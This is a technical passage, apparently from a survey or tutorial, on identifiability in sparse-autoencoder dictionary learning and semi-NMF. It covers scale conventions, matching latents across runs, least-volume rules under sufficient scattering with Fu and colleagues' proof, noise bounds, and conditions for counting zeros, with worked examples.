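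**Squared penalties on both factors.** Here the loss contains ‖w_k‖² + λ‖h_k‖₂² for each latent, where ‖h_k‖₂ is the length of the latent's row of codes. Rescaling by c turns this into

‖w_k‖²/c² + λc²‖h_k‖₂².

A very small c makes the first term large and a very large c does the same to the second. The minimum is at c² = ‖w_k‖ / (√λ‖h_k‖₂), where the two terms are equal and add up to

2√λ·‖w_k‖·‖h_k‖₂.

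For instance, with λ = 1, an atom of length 1 and codes of length 4 give a penalty of 1 + 16 = 17. Doubling the atom and halving the codes makes both lengths 2 and reduces the penalty to 4 + 4 = 8. The loss thus sets the scale without a convention. At that scale, the penalty depends only on the product of the two lengths, much like the norm-weighted L1 penalty but with ‖h_k‖₂ in place of total activation.

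| Training loss | Effect of rescaling one latent | What sets the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Plain L1, free norms | Loss falls as the codes shrink | Nothing |
| Plain L1, unit-norm atoms | The constraint forbids it | The constraint |
| Norm-weighted L1 | None | Folding after training |
| L0 or tanh penalty with JumpReLU | None, if the threshold rescales too | A unit-norm constraint or folding |
| TopK on raw activations | Can change which latents are kept | Usually a unit-norm constraint |
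| TopK on activation × norm | None | Folding after training |
| Squared penalties on both factors | Loss rises on either side of one best scale | The loss itself |

### Which convention current recipes use

Recipes from 2025 and 2026 use both conventions, mostly depending on the activation function. Unit norms remain common with TopK and its variants. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) resets the decoder columns of its TopK autoencoders to length 1 after every update. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) imposes the same constraint on TopK autoencoders for vision models and describes it as standard practice. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) also uses unit norms, with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of exactly k for each input.

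Free decoder norms are more typical of JumpReLU training. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) follows Anthropic's 2025 procedure for its JumpReLU autoencoders. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), the baseline autoencoders start with decoder norms of 0.1 and multiply their activations by those norms.

The plain L1 loss, which made unit norms necessary, has fallen out of favour. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a widely used open-source library, labels L1, Gated and TopK autoencoders "legacy" and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU. The unit-norm convention remains in use, partly because it makes activations comparable. *Sparse but Wrong* explains that a trained BatchTopK autoencoder becomes a JumpReLU autoencoder with a single threshold for all latents. When the atoms have unit norm, that threshold is the minimum length of a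 contribution from any latent. If their norms differed, the minimum length would vary between latents.

Finished dictionaries usually have atoms of length 1 under either convention, because Anthropic and He et al. both fold free decoder norms into the activations before analysing the latents. The latents of an autoencoder with unfolded norms are best compared after multiplying each activation by its decoder norm.

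### Order, and matching latents between runs

No norm convention fixes the order of the latents. Reordering them doesn't change any of the losses above, so a dictionary with r atoms has r! equally good orderings, and latent 20 in one run need not correspond to latent 20 in another.

Some training methods impose a partial order on the latents. Matryoshka autoencoders, as Decode Research describes them, must reconstruct the data several times, for example with the first 4,096 latents, then the first 8,192 and finally all 16,384. More general latents, which activate more often, therefore tend to come first. Latents within the same block, such as the first 4,096, can still swap places.

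To compare two runs, researchers usually look for the ordering that makes their dictionaries most alike. They measure the similarity of atom i in the first run and atom j in the second by the cosine of the angle between them,

s_ij = w_iᵀw'_j / (‖w_i‖·‖w'_j‖),

and look for the permutation π that maximises the total

Σ_i s_iπ(i).

This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly without trying all r! permutations. For unit-norm atoms, the same permutation also minimises the total squared distance between paired atoms. Positive rescaling does not change the cosine, so the norms can differ between runs. Two opposite atoms score −1 and do not match, which is correct for nonnegative codes.

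Suppose the first run found the atoms a_1 and a_2 and the second found b_1 and b_2. Their cosines are

```
                     b_1 = (12/13, 5/13)    b_2 = (0, 1)
a_1 = (1, 0)                0.92                0.00
a_2 = (0.8, 0.6)            0.97                0.60
```

The closest pair is a_2 and b_1, but choosing it leaves a_1 with b_2, for a total similarity of 0.97. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a_1 with b_1 and a_2 with b_2, for a total of 1.52.

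Gerasimov and colleagues instead pair each atom with its nearest neighbour in the other run and count a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. Several atoms may share a neighbour. In the example, both a_1 and a_2 match b_1, whereas one-to-one matching with the same threshold would accept only a_1. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Hungarian algorithm, the results differed little, and 97.8% of the latents that matched under at least one method matched under both. Speed is a good reason to prefer nearest neighbours, since the Hungarian algorithm's worst-case running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of latents.

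Matching corrects for order and scale but may not detect mixing. In the two unit-norm factorizations of the two-latent example, the first atoms are identical and score 1. The second atoms, (0, 1) and (−0.71, 0.71), are 45 degrees apart and score 0.71, so both latents count as recovered at a threshold of 0.7. The first latent's perfect score is misleading too, because its codes have changed from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 2). Two random directions in the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.7 in high dimensions is strong evidence against coincidence, but it is much weaker evidence that two latents are the same.

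Comparing the codes as well as the atoms exposes the change in the first latent, whose two rows of codes have a cosine of 0.87. When the atoms are linearly independent and both factorizations are exact, a complete test is available. The mixing matrix is Q = W'⁺W, where W'⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W', and the two factorizations are essentially the same exactly when each row and each column of Q has a single nonzero entry, which must be positive. Here

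```
Q = [ 1  1    ]
    [ 0  1.41 ]
```

and the 1 in the upper right corner reveals the mixing. Overcomplete dictionaries do not allow this test, because linearly dependent atoms do not determine a unique Q.

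## Choosing the dictionary of least volume: sufficiently scattered codes

Every invertible nonnegative mixing matrix turns one exact factorization into another, so we need a rule to choose among them. One of the older rules is to choose the dictionary that fits most tightly around the data. It comes from remote sensing, where each pixel of an image mixes the spectra of a few materials and the task is to recover those spectra. Researchers conjectured in the 1990s that the smallest simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart) enclosing all the pixels has the true spectra at its corners. In 2017, Fu and colleagues proved a uniqueness theorem that is a version of this conjecture suited to semi-NMF.

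### The rule and the condition

The volume of a dictionary is √det(WᵀW). For one atom this is its length, for two atoms the area of the parallelogram they span, and so on. With 𝟏 for the vector of ones, the rule is

minimise det(WᵀW) subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0, H𝟏 = 𝟏.

The last constraint sets the scale by fixing each latent's total activation at one.

The rule can also do without a convention for the scale. Let

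V = √det(WᵀW) · ‖h_1‖₁ · … · ‖h_r‖₁,

the volume times all the latents' totals. Rescaling a latent multiplies one factor of V by c and divides another by c, so V does not change, and when every total is one, V is just the volume. The rule therefore picks the factorization with the smallest V. In the two-latent example, V is 1·2·2 = 4 for the original and 1·4·2 = 8 for the second factorization, so the rule picks the original.

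The theorem of Fu and colleagues concerns data X = WH in which W has full column rank and each true latent totals one. If the true codes are sufficiently scattered, every solution of the minimisation problem equals (W, H) up to reordering. Sufficient scattering has two parts, and both refer to a round cone

C = {x : 𝟏ᵀx ≥ √(r−1)·‖x‖}

and its dual

C* = {y : 𝟏ᵀy ≥ ‖y‖}.

1. The cone of the codes contains the round cone: C ⊆ cone(H).
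2. The dual cone of the codes meets the boundary of C* only along the coordinate axes: cone(H)* ∩ bd C* = {λe_k : λ ≥ 0, k = 1, …, r}.

The cosine of the angle between x and the diagonal 𝟏 is 𝟏ᵀx/(√r·‖x‖), so C consists of all vectors within a fixed angle of the diagonal. For three latents that angle is about 35 degrees, while the coordinate axes are about 55 degrees from the diagonal. The codes can therefore satisfy the first part of the condition without reaching the axes, whereas separable codes must reach them. C is the widest round cone around the diagonal that fits inside the nonnegative orthant. Its intersection with the face where latent k is zero is the single ray through 𝟏 − e_k, where the other latents are equally active.

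The second part prevents ties in volume. The dual cone always contains the axes, because the codes are nonnegative, and the axes always lie on the boundary of C*. If the dual cone contained any other vector on that boundary, a different factorization might have the same volume. Codes that meet the first part usually also meet the second.

The codes must contain zeros even when r is large and the round cone is narrow (its angle is about 6 degrees for 100 latents), because the cone still touches every face of the orthant. Each latent needs at least r − 1 zeros, and the codes in which latent k is off must span all r − 1 other latents. The vector 𝟏 − e_k lies in the cone of the codes and has a zero in position k, so it is a combination of only the codes in which latent k is off. If these codes did not span the other latents, some nonzero vector v with v_k = 0 would be perpendicular to all of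 them, and hence to 𝟏 − e_k. For small t > 0, the vector e_k + tv would then lie in the dual cone, because its inner product is zero with the codes in which latent k is off and positive with the rest. But its entries would sum to 1 and its length would be √(1 + t²‖v‖²), which is greater than 1, so it would lie outside C*, contradicting the first part of the condition.

With two latents, the condition is no weaker than separability, because √(r−1) = 1 and 𝟏ᵀx ≥ ‖x‖ holds for every nonnegative x, so C is the whole quarter-plane. The rule then always returns atoms that point along the two outermost data points. For the earlier codes (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), it therefore selects the separable alternative instead of the true factorization. If the true atoms span an area of one, V is 5.33 for the alternative and 16 for the truth.

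### The proof

Let (W, H) be the true factorization and let W' = WQ⁻¹, H' = QH be any competitor, with every latent in both totalling one. The proof compares their volumes:

det(W'ᵀW') = det(WᵀW) / det(Q)².

It is enough to show that |det Q| ≤ 1, with equality only when Q is a permutation matrix.

Since H𝟏 = 𝟏 and QH𝟏 = 𝟏, we have Q𝟏 = 𝟏, so each row of Q sums to one.

Because QH ≥ 0, each row q_i of Q lies in cone(H)*, the dual cone of the codes. The first part of the condition requires C to lie inside cone(H), and duality reverses inclusions, so cone(H)* lies inside C*. Each row therefore lies in C* and satisfies ‖q_i‖ ≤ 𝟏ᵀq_i = 1.

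Hadamard's inequality then bounds the determinant. It states that a parallelepiped with edges of given lengths has the greatest volume when the edges are perpendicular, which gives

|det Q| ≤ ‖q_1‖ · … · ‖q_r‖ ≤ 𝟏ᵀq_1 · … · 𝟏ᵀq_r = 1.

No competing dictionary has a smaller volume than the true one. If one has the same volume, both inequalities are equalities, so ‖q_i‖ = 𝟏ᵀq_i for every row q_i of Q. Each row therefore lies in cone(H)* and on the boundary of C*, so by the second part of the condition it lies along a coordinate axis. Its entries sum to one, so it is one of e_1, …, e_r. Since Q is invertible, its rows are distinct, so Q is a permutation matrix.

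The dictionary W affects the comparison only through det(WᵀW), a positive constant factor in the volume of every competing dictionary. Its atoms may therefore have any signs and may be nearly parallel, as long as the fit is exact.

### Nine codes, none of them pure

A family of codes for three latents shows how far the condition relaxes separability. Let W be the identity matrix and take the six orderings of (1−a, a, 0) together with the three orderings of (½, ½, 0), for some a between 0 and ½:

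```
      [ 1-a  1-a   a    a    0    0    ½   ½   0 ]
H  =  [  a    0   1-a   0   1-a   a    ½   0   ½ ]
      [  0    a    0   1-a   a   1-a   0   ½   ½ ]
```

When a > 0, every data point has exactly two active latents, so no code is pure. The values of each latent sum to 3, and V = 1·3·3·3 = 27.

The entries of each of the nine codes sum to one, so the codes are points in a triangle whose corners are the three atoms. They lie on its sides and outline the triangle with its corners cut off. The round cone C meets the triangle in its inscribed circle, which touches each side at the midpoint. When a is small, the cuts are close to the corners and miss the circle, and they move inwards as a grows.

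The cut near the first corner runs along h_1 = 1 − a. It corresponds to the vector y = (−a, 1−a, 1−a) in the dual cone, because yᵀh = (1−a) − h_1, which is never negative for these codes. This y lies strictly inside C* when ‖y‖ < 𝟏ᵀy, that is, when

a² + 2(1−a)² < (2−3a)².

This simplifies to 0 < 2(1−a)(1−3a), which holds exactly when a < 1/3. By symmetry, the other two cuts give the same limit, so the codes are sufficiently scattered exactly when a < 1/3. At a = 0.3, the rule still recovers the atoms, even though each data point from the first six codes is a 70:30 mixture of two atoms.

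At a = 0.4 it does not. Using the three cuts as the rows of Q gives Q = 0.6J − I, where J is the matrix of ones. Each code h becomes (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) − h, and the dictionary becomes 0.75J − I:

```
        [ -0.25   0.75   0.75 ]
W'  =   [  0.75  -0.25   0.75 ]
        [  0.75   0.75  -0.25 ]
```

For example, the code (0.6, 0.4, 0) becomes (0, 0.2, 0.6), and 0.2 times the second atom plus 0.6 times the third gives back (0.6, 0.4, 0). The fit is exact and the codes are nonnegative. The determinant of W' is 1.25 and each latent now totals 2.4, so V = 1.25·2.4³ = 17.28, compared with 27 for the true factorization. In the triangle picture, an upside-down triangle with 64% of the original's area encloses the same nine points.

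At a = 0.4, no other factorization has a dictionary of smaller volume than W'. The determinant of Q is linear in each row, so when the rows are scaled to sum to one, its absolute value is largest with every row on an edge of the dual cone. This cone has six edges, the three axes and the three cuts, and the three cuts give the largest determinant of any three edges. The rule therefore always returns W', which is the wrong dictionary.

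For other values of a, the same construction gives a competitor with V = 27(2−3a)²:

| a | Sufficiently scattered? | V, true factors | V, competitor from the three cuts | Least-volume choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 27 | 52.92 | Truth |
| 0.3 | Yes | 27 | 32.67 | Truth |
| 1/3 | Only the first part holds | 27 | 27 | Tie |
| 0.4 | No | 27 | 17.28 | Competitor |
| 0.5 | No | 27 | 6.75 | Competitor |

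At a = 1/3 the two factorizations have equal volumes, the kind of tie that the second part of the condition excludes. At a = ½ every data point is an equal mixture of two true atoms. The competing factorization represents each pair as a single atom, with codes such as (0, 0, ½), and the rule selects it because its atoms lie directly along the data. If a network's concepts occurred only in equal pairs, this rule would return the pairs instead of the individual concepts.

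Counting nonzeros ranks the two factorizations the other way at a = 0.4, since the truth has 18 and the competitor 21.

### What fixing the totals costs

The older version of the rule requires the codes of each data point to sum to one. Fu and colleagues instead require the activations of each latent to sum to one, which any factorization can satisfy after its latents are rescaled.

The old constraint restricts the data, because rescaling the latents can't always make every code sum to one. The two-latent example has the codes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Rescaling the latents by c_1 and c_2 gives the sums c_1, c_2 and c_1 + c_2, which can't all be one. Activations in a language model would rarely meet the constraint either, since the number and strength of the active latents vary between tokens.

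When all the atoms are nonnegative, dividing each data point by the sum of its entries enforces the old constraint. This doesn't work with signed atoms, because an atom's entries may sum to zero or to a negative number. Fu and colleagues add that the division can amplify noise and, in text mining, often worsens the conditioning of the data matrix. The volume in their version is no longer that of a simplex enclosing the data, so the geometric picture is lost. The triangle picture applied to the nine codes because they happen to satisfy both constraints.

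The new constraint has a less obvious cost. A common scale for the latents leaves the set of factorizations unchanged, but it can change whether the codes are sufficiently scattered, because the round cone treats all the latents alike. Vu Thanh and Gillis (2026), in *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, appear to be the first to point this out. Their example is

```
      [ 1   0   0.4   0    0.1 ]
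H  =  [ 0   1   0     0.4  0.1 ]
      [ 0   0   0.6   0.6  0.8 ]
```

These codes are sufficiently scattered, but their latents total 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and dividing each latent by its total gives codes that no longer meet the condition. The theorem applies to codes whose latents have equal totals, so it gives no guarantee here.

The least-volume rule still works in this case. The rescaled codes have a dual cone with five edges, and among the ten triples of edges, the three coordinate axes give the largest determinant, so the true dictionary has the least volume. The condition is therefore sufficient for recovery but not necessary. Dorrell and colleagues make the same point about earlier scattering conditions in general. Those conditions compare the codes with a fixed shape whatever the dictionary, whereas penalties on both factors lead to an ellipse that depends on the dictionary.

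Vu Thanh and Gillis then include the last data point ten times instead of once. This leaves the cone of the codes unchanged but raises the third latent's total from 2 to 9.2. With totals scaled to one and a dictionary whose squared volume is 1, they give another exact factorization with a squared volume of 0.41, so the rule now fails. Under the older constraint, the repetition would have made no difference, because the result depends only on which data points occur.

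The more active a latent is in total, the harder it can be to recover under the new constraint. Vu Thanh and Gillis call this ironic, because one would expect an abundant material to be easy to identify. The difficulty disappears for a latent that is the only active one at some data point. For language models, this dependence on total activity means that the mixture of texts in the dataset could affect which dictionary has the least volume, even if every text still appears at least once.

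Nested supports cause a more basic failure, which no choice of totals avoids. Suppose latent 1 is active only where latent 2 is, as might happen with a specific concept and a general one, such as "dog" and "animal". For a small enough t > 0,

w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 = (w_1 + tw_2)h_1 + w_2(h_2 − th_1),

and the new codes h_2 − th_1 are still nonnegative. Adding a multiple of one atom to another leaves the volume unchanged, but the second latent's total falls. V falls too, so the rule never selects the true factorization. It prefers one in which the atom for "dog" has absorbed part of the atom for "animal", and in which the "animal" latent is weaker on dogs. Nested supports also violate the scattering condition: wherever latent 2 is off, latent 1 is off as well, so these codes cannot span all the other latents.

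### The largest codes, and codes of either sign

Replacing H by QH multiplies det(HHᵀ) by det(Q)², while the squared volume of the dictionary is divided by the same number. The product of the two is the same for every exact factorization of X with r atoms, so minimising the volume of the dictionary is equivalent to maximising the volume of the codes, √det(HHᵀ), with the latents' totals fixed. Vu Thanh and Gillis use this equivalence to carry the uniqueness theorem over to maximum-volume codes. (The maximum-volume method mentioned earlier enlarges the dictionary instead, which is a different rule.)

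The equivalence helps explain why the rule tends to favour sparse codes. The volume of the codes is large when the rows of H are long and close to perpendicular, and two nonnegative rows are perpendicular only if they are never active at the same data point. In the two-latent example, with each latent scaled so that its entries sum to 2, det(HHᵀ) is 3 for the original factorization and 0.75 for the second, whose latents overlap more.

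*Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization* (Hu and Huang, 2023) extended the rule to codes with entries of either sign. Hu and Huang minimise the volume of the dictionary while limiting the sum of absolute values in each row of H to one. They derived this rule from the usual L1 penalty by replacing a weighted sum of the atoms' lengths with a product, and then replacing the product with the volume.

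Their scattering condition concerns a hypercube instead of the nonnegative orthant. Scale each true latent so that its absolute values sum to one, and consider all the vectors Hs in which every entry of s is between −1 and 1. These vectors form a set inside the hypercube [−1, 1]ʳ. The set must contain the unit ball, and its boundary may touch the ball only at the points ±e_k. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, a paper on identifying linear systems with unknown sparse inputs, write the condition as an inequality:

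‖vᵀH‖₁ ≥ ‖v‖₂ for every v, with equality only if v has at most one nonzero entry.

The proof is the same as before. Each row q_i of the mixing matrix Q produces a new latent q_iᵀH with absolute sum at most one, so ‖q_i‖ ≤ 1, and Hadamard's inequality gives |det Q| ≤ 1. If equality holds, Q can only permute the latents and change their signs.

This inequality can also be applied to nonnegative codes, but it is stricter than the condition for semi-NMF. If y is in the dual cone and each latent sums to one, then yᵀH has no negative entries and ‖yᵀH‖₁ = 𝟏ᵀy, so the inequality reduces to membership in C*. The signed version must also hold for all other vectors, because competing factorizations may have negative codes. At a = 0.25 the nine codes are sufficiently scattered for semi-NMF, but v = (1, −1, 0) violates the inequality, since ‖vᵀH‖₁ = 1.33 is less than ‖v‖₂ = 1.41. Knowing that the codes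 are nonnegative therefore extends the guarantee to codes that the signed theorem does not cover.

Hu and Huang also calculate how much data random codes need. In their model, each coefficient is nonzero with probability p, independently of the others, and the nonzero values come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The probability that the codes fail the condition's main inequality is at most

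4·exp(r log r − np(1−p)).

With 100 latents, each active on 10% of data points, 5,200 data points bring this bound below 1%. The required number of data points grows roughly as r log r when p is fixed. This result depends largely on the latents being active independently, which makes nested supports extremely unlikely in a large sample, but concepts in language often occur together.

These guarantees apply to the global minimum of a nonconvex problem, and an algorithm may not reach it. In Hu and Huang's experiments on synthetic data that met their condition, their algorithms reached the global minimum in almost all cases. The theorem also requires linearly independent atoms. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) covers some overcomplete dictionaries by combining the volume with an L1 penalty.

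### Checking whether codes are sufficiently scattered

Separability is easy to check by looking for a pure code for each latent. Sufficient scattering is NP-hard to check in general, so no known method is fast in every case. The first part of the condition fails if some y in the dual cone has entries that sum to one and a length greater than one. Finding the longest such y means maximising its length, a convex function, over a polytope. The maximum is reached at a corner, but the number of corners can grow exponentially with r.

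Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, describe what they believe is the first exact check. It begins with a quick test, using r linear programs, of whether the cone of the codes contains the r vectors 𝟏 − e_k where the round cone touches the faces of the orthant. If the codes pass, the commercial solver Gurobi searches for the longest y with entries between −1 and 1. Gillis and Luce argue that this limit on the entries does not affect the answer. The search stops as soon as it finds a y of length greater than one. Otherwise it must also confirm that the only vectors y of length one are e_1, …, e_r.

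Codes can pass the quick test and still fail the condition. The nine codes pass the test for every value of a because they include the orderings of (½, ½, 0), which are exactly the directions the test checks. At a = 0.4, however, they fail the condition.

Gillis and Luce tried the full check on random codes with a fixed number of active latents per data point, running 20 trials for each setting. With up to 10 latents and ten data points per latent, the average time was at most 6.3 seconds. All 20 trials reached the five-minute limit with 15 latents and 8 active at a time, and with 20 latents and between 6 and 12 active. The check was slowest near the boundary between codes that satisfy the condition and codes that don't. Far from the boundary, the quick test or an early counterexample usually gave the answer. With more data points, codes with more active latents could pass.

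They also factorized five hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths per pixel, using between 3 and 7 materials. Each check took less than 15 seconds:

| Image | Latents | Zeros in the codes | Passes the quick test | Sufficiently scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samson | 3 | 40% | No | No |
| Terrain | 4 | 40% | Yes | No |
| Jasper Ridge | 4 | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Urban | 6 | 50% | Yes | Yes |
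| San Diego airport | 7 | 53% | Yes | Yes |

These checks use the estimated codes because the true ones are unknown. If the estimated codes pass, the fitted factors are the only least-volume factorization of their product W'H', which differs from the data by the reconstruction error. Whether the fitted factors are also close to the true ones depends on the true codes and on how the least-volume rule responds to noise.

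Sparse autoencoders have hundreds or thousands of latents, far beyond the sizes at which the exact check finished. Showing that codes are not sufficiently scattered can still be feasible, because it takes only a single y, which can be verified with a matrix multiplication. Nested supports give such a y directly. A search that runs out of time without finding one is weaker evidence that the codes are sufficiently scattered.

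### How errors grow with noise

Real activations never fit X = WH exactly, so the least-volume rule has to allow some reconstruction error. A dictionary with less volume than the true one can then satisfy the rule. For any noise level, however small, there are data whose true codes are sufficiently scattered but whose least-volume dictionary is far from the true one.

At a = 0.33 the nine codes are sufficiently scattered, but the competitor from the three cuts has a V of 27.54 against 27. The gap is 2%, so a small disturbance could make the competitor's V the smaller one.

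Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, obtain a guarantee by demanding a margin. They require the cone of the codes to contain a larger set,

C_p = {x ≥ 0 : 𝟏ᵀx ≥ p‖x‖},

for some p between 1 and √(r−1). At p = 1 this set is the whole orthant, so the codes must be separable. As p approaches √(r−1) it shrinks to the round cone C. For three or more latents, codes are sufficiently scattered exactly when they meet this expanded condition for some p < √(r−1), so p measures the margin. The nine codes have p = 1 at a = 0, about 1.23 at a = 0.2 and about 1.37 at a = 0.3, and they reach the limit of √2 ≈ 1.41 at a = 1/3.

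The theorem covers the older version of the rule, in which each data point's codes sum to one, and places no sign restriction on the dictionary. Let ε be the largest reconstruction error allowed at any data point, which must also bound the noise, and let σ be the smallest singular value of W, which is small when the atoms are nearly dependent. With q = √(r − p²), the noise must satisfy

ε ≤ c_1 · (min{q, √2} − 1)² · (q²/p²) · σ/r^(9/2).

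After the best reordering, every atom is then within

c_2 · ‖W‖ · (r^(7/2)/σ) · (p²/q²) · √(ε / min{q² − 1, 1})

of the true one, where c_1 and c_2 are constants that do not depend on the data and ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The dictionary thus matters once there is noise, although it played no part in the exact theorem.

The error in the atoms grows at most with the square root of the noise, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the bound tenfold. When the codes are close to separable, a second theorem gives a better bound, which is the sum of a term proportional to the noise ε and a term proportional to p − 1. For exactly separable codes the second term is zero, so reducing the noise a hundredfold reduces the bound a hundredfold.

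The permitted noise shrinks quickly as the margin narrows. For the nine codes, the formula allows about 19 times less noise at a = 0.3 than at a = 0.2. The permitted noise also shrinks as the number of latents grows. The factor r^(9/2) alone is about 10¹³ for 768 latents, so the theorem gives no practical guarantee at the size of a language model's activations. This is a worst-case bound, and typical data may tolerate much more noise.

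In practice, researchers usually minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ·log det(WᵀW + δI), where λ sets the strength of the volume penalty and the small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite. Vu Thanh and Gillis, working with nonnegative spectra, found that this penalty distorts weak atoms first, because shrinking them reduces the volume with little loss of accuracy. In the Samson image, water reflects much less light than soil or trees, and its estimated spectrum contained 24 zeros at λ = 1 and 36 at λ = 50, when it should have contained none. In another image, Moffett, one atom became zero at λ = 50.

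Maximising the volume of the codes avoids the collapse, even though it is equivalent to minimising the volume of the dictionary when the data are exact. But when each data point's codes sum to one, a strong penalty of this kind biases the solution by pushing each data point towards a single latent and making all the latents equally common. Vu Thanh and Gillis therefore also tried scaling each row of codes to length one inside the penalty, which removes the pressure towards equal frequencies. This was more accurate than the minimum-volume method on synthetic spectra whose codes did not sum to one, but nobody has proved that it recovers the true factors, even without noise.

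## Choosing the sparsest codes: counting zeros and penalising activation

On the nine codes at a = 0.4, the least-volume rule returns the wrong dictionary, even though the true codes have more zeros than the ones it returns. Sparse autoencoders are trained with losses that favour few active latents or little total activation, not small volume. Each of these two criteria gives a selection rule for semi-NMF. The first selects the factorization with the fewest nonzero codes, and the second the one with the smallest norm-weighted L1 penalty.

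### Zeros are codes on a hyperplane

A new latent qᵀH is zero at a data point with code x when qᵀx = 0, so its zeros are the codes on the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to q. The zeros of the original latent k are the codes on the coordinate hyperplane x_k = 0. If every other hyperplane through the origin contains fewer codes than each coordinate hyperplane, then any mixture of two or more original latents has fewer zeros than any original latent, and the true codes have the fewest nonzeros.

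That condition is stricter than it needs to be. Let z_k be the number of zeros of latent k and z(q) the number of codes with qᵀx = 0. The truth has fewer nonzeros than every alternative exactly when

z(q) < z_k for every k with q_k ≠ 0,

for every q in the dual cone that has at least two nonzero entries.

This condition is sufficient because any admissible Q has a nonzero determinant, so we can pair each row i with a different latent σ(i) such that the entry of Q in row i and column σ(i) is nonzero. New latent i then has at most as many zeros as original latent σ(i), and strictly fewer if row i mixes latents. Summed over all rows, QH has fewer zeros than H unless Q only reorders and rescales the latents. Conversely, if some q violates the condition for latent k, replacing latent k by qᵀH keeps the mixing matrix invertible and loses no zeros, so the true codes are at best tied for the most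 zeros.

Separable codes always meet the condition. When the codes are separable, every admissible q is nonnegative, so a latent that mixes k with l is active wherever either of them is. The mixture is therefore active at the data point where only l is active, even though latent k is zero there.

The nine codes meet this condition for every a strictly between 0 and ½. In the triangle picture, each side holds three codes, and any other line holds at most two because it meets the triangle's boundary in at most two points. Counting zeros therefore recovers the true codes at a = 0.4, where they have 9 zeros and the least-volume competitor has 6, whereas least volume fails from a = 1/3. At a = ½ the codes coincide at the midpoints of the sides, three at each. A line through two midpoints then holds six codes and a side only three, so counting zeros selects the competitor.

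Least volume can also succeed where counting zeros fails. Without the three equal mixtures, the remaining six codes have the same cone as before, so least volume still recovers the truth for a < 1/3. But each side now contains two codes, and so does each cut across a corner. The truth and the competitor therefore both have six zeros, and counting cannot distinguish them.

Repeated data points can make counting zeros fail, as well as least volume. At a = 0.4, suppose the code (0.6, 0.4, 0) occurs three times instead of once. Four codes then lie on the cut across the first corner, but the first latent is still zero at only three, so replacing that latent with the cut increases the number of zeros.

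### Published conditions for counting

Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, study a related rule for factorizations with r = rank(X) atoms. Each code may have at most k < r nonzeros, of either sign, and they ask when only one such factorization exists. A TopK autoencoder imposes the same kind of cap on nonzeros.

They prove that the factorization is essentially unique if, for each latent, one can find

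⌊r(r−2)/(r−k)⌋ + 1

data points where that latent is off, any r − 1 of which are linearly independent. (The brackets mean rounding down.) The proof is a counting argument. The points where latent j is off lie on a hyperplane F, the span of the other atoms. Suppose a competitor's atoms do not generate F. Each of the competitor's r hyperplanes then contains at most r − 2 of the chosen points, because r − 1 of them would determine F. But every code has at least r − k zeros, so every point lies on at least r − k of those hyperplanes. N points therefore need N(r − k) ≤ r(r − 2), which the condition rules out. Every competitor must share all r hyperplanes, and these fix the atoms up to scale, since each atom spans the line where the other r − 1 hyperplanes meet.

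With 10 latents and at most 5 active at a time, each latent needs 17 such points. One data point can count towards five latents, so 34 well-placed points could be enough. An earlier theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein requires k + 1 points on every subspace spanned by k atoms, or 1,512 points in this case.

When k = r − 1, each code needs only one zero and the requirement rises to about r³ points in total. Cohen and Gillis reduce it by identifying the hyperplanes in sequence. The j-th latent then needs more than (r − j + 1)(r − 2) points, so three latents need at least 4, 3 and 2 points. They also disprove a 2005 theorem by Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, which required only r points per hyperplane. Their counterexample has nine points in three dimensions, with three points on each plane in two different sets of three planes. For four latents, they construct 32 points that have two factorizations,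 with eight points on each hyperplane.

Such coincidences have probability zero if the strengths are random. With three latents and nonnegative codes they are impossible, because a line that doesn't run along a side of a triangle meets its boundary in at most two points. Cohen and Gillis note that three points per plane are then enough, instead of four, and leave the extension to more latents open.

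Hu and Huang point out that the cap allows no outliers, so the theorem doesn't apply to a dataset if even one data point lacks a k-sparse code.

Abdolali and Gillis (2020), in *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, do take nonnegativity into account. Because each data point's codes sum to one in this model, the data lie in the polytope whose corners are the atoms. A facet of this polytope is a side in two dimensions or a face in three. With d = rank(X), their facet-based conditions are:

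1. No atom lies in the convex hull of the others.
2. The codes are nonnegative and sum to one at each data point.
3. Each facet of the atoms' polytope contains at least s distinct data points, for some s ≥ d, and at least d − 1 of them generate the facet.
4. Every other facet of the data's convex hull contains fewer than s distinct data points.

Any two factorizations that meet these conditions, each with its own s, have the same atoms. Otherwise, the one with the larger s would have a facet that the other lacks, and this facet would contain more points than the other's fourth condition allows.

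When r = d, the third condition means that each latent is zero at r or more distinct data points. Sufficient scattering implies r − 1 such points. The facet-based conditions require one more, but the points can be close together. Counting distinct points also removes the problem with repeated data. Separable codes don't always meet the third condition, because a dataset of only the r pure points has just r − 1 on each facet. Abdolali and Gillis explain how to relax the condition to cover that case.

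The theory doesn't require r = d. For example, the atoms can be the four corners of a square in a plane, a case the least-volume theorem excludes.

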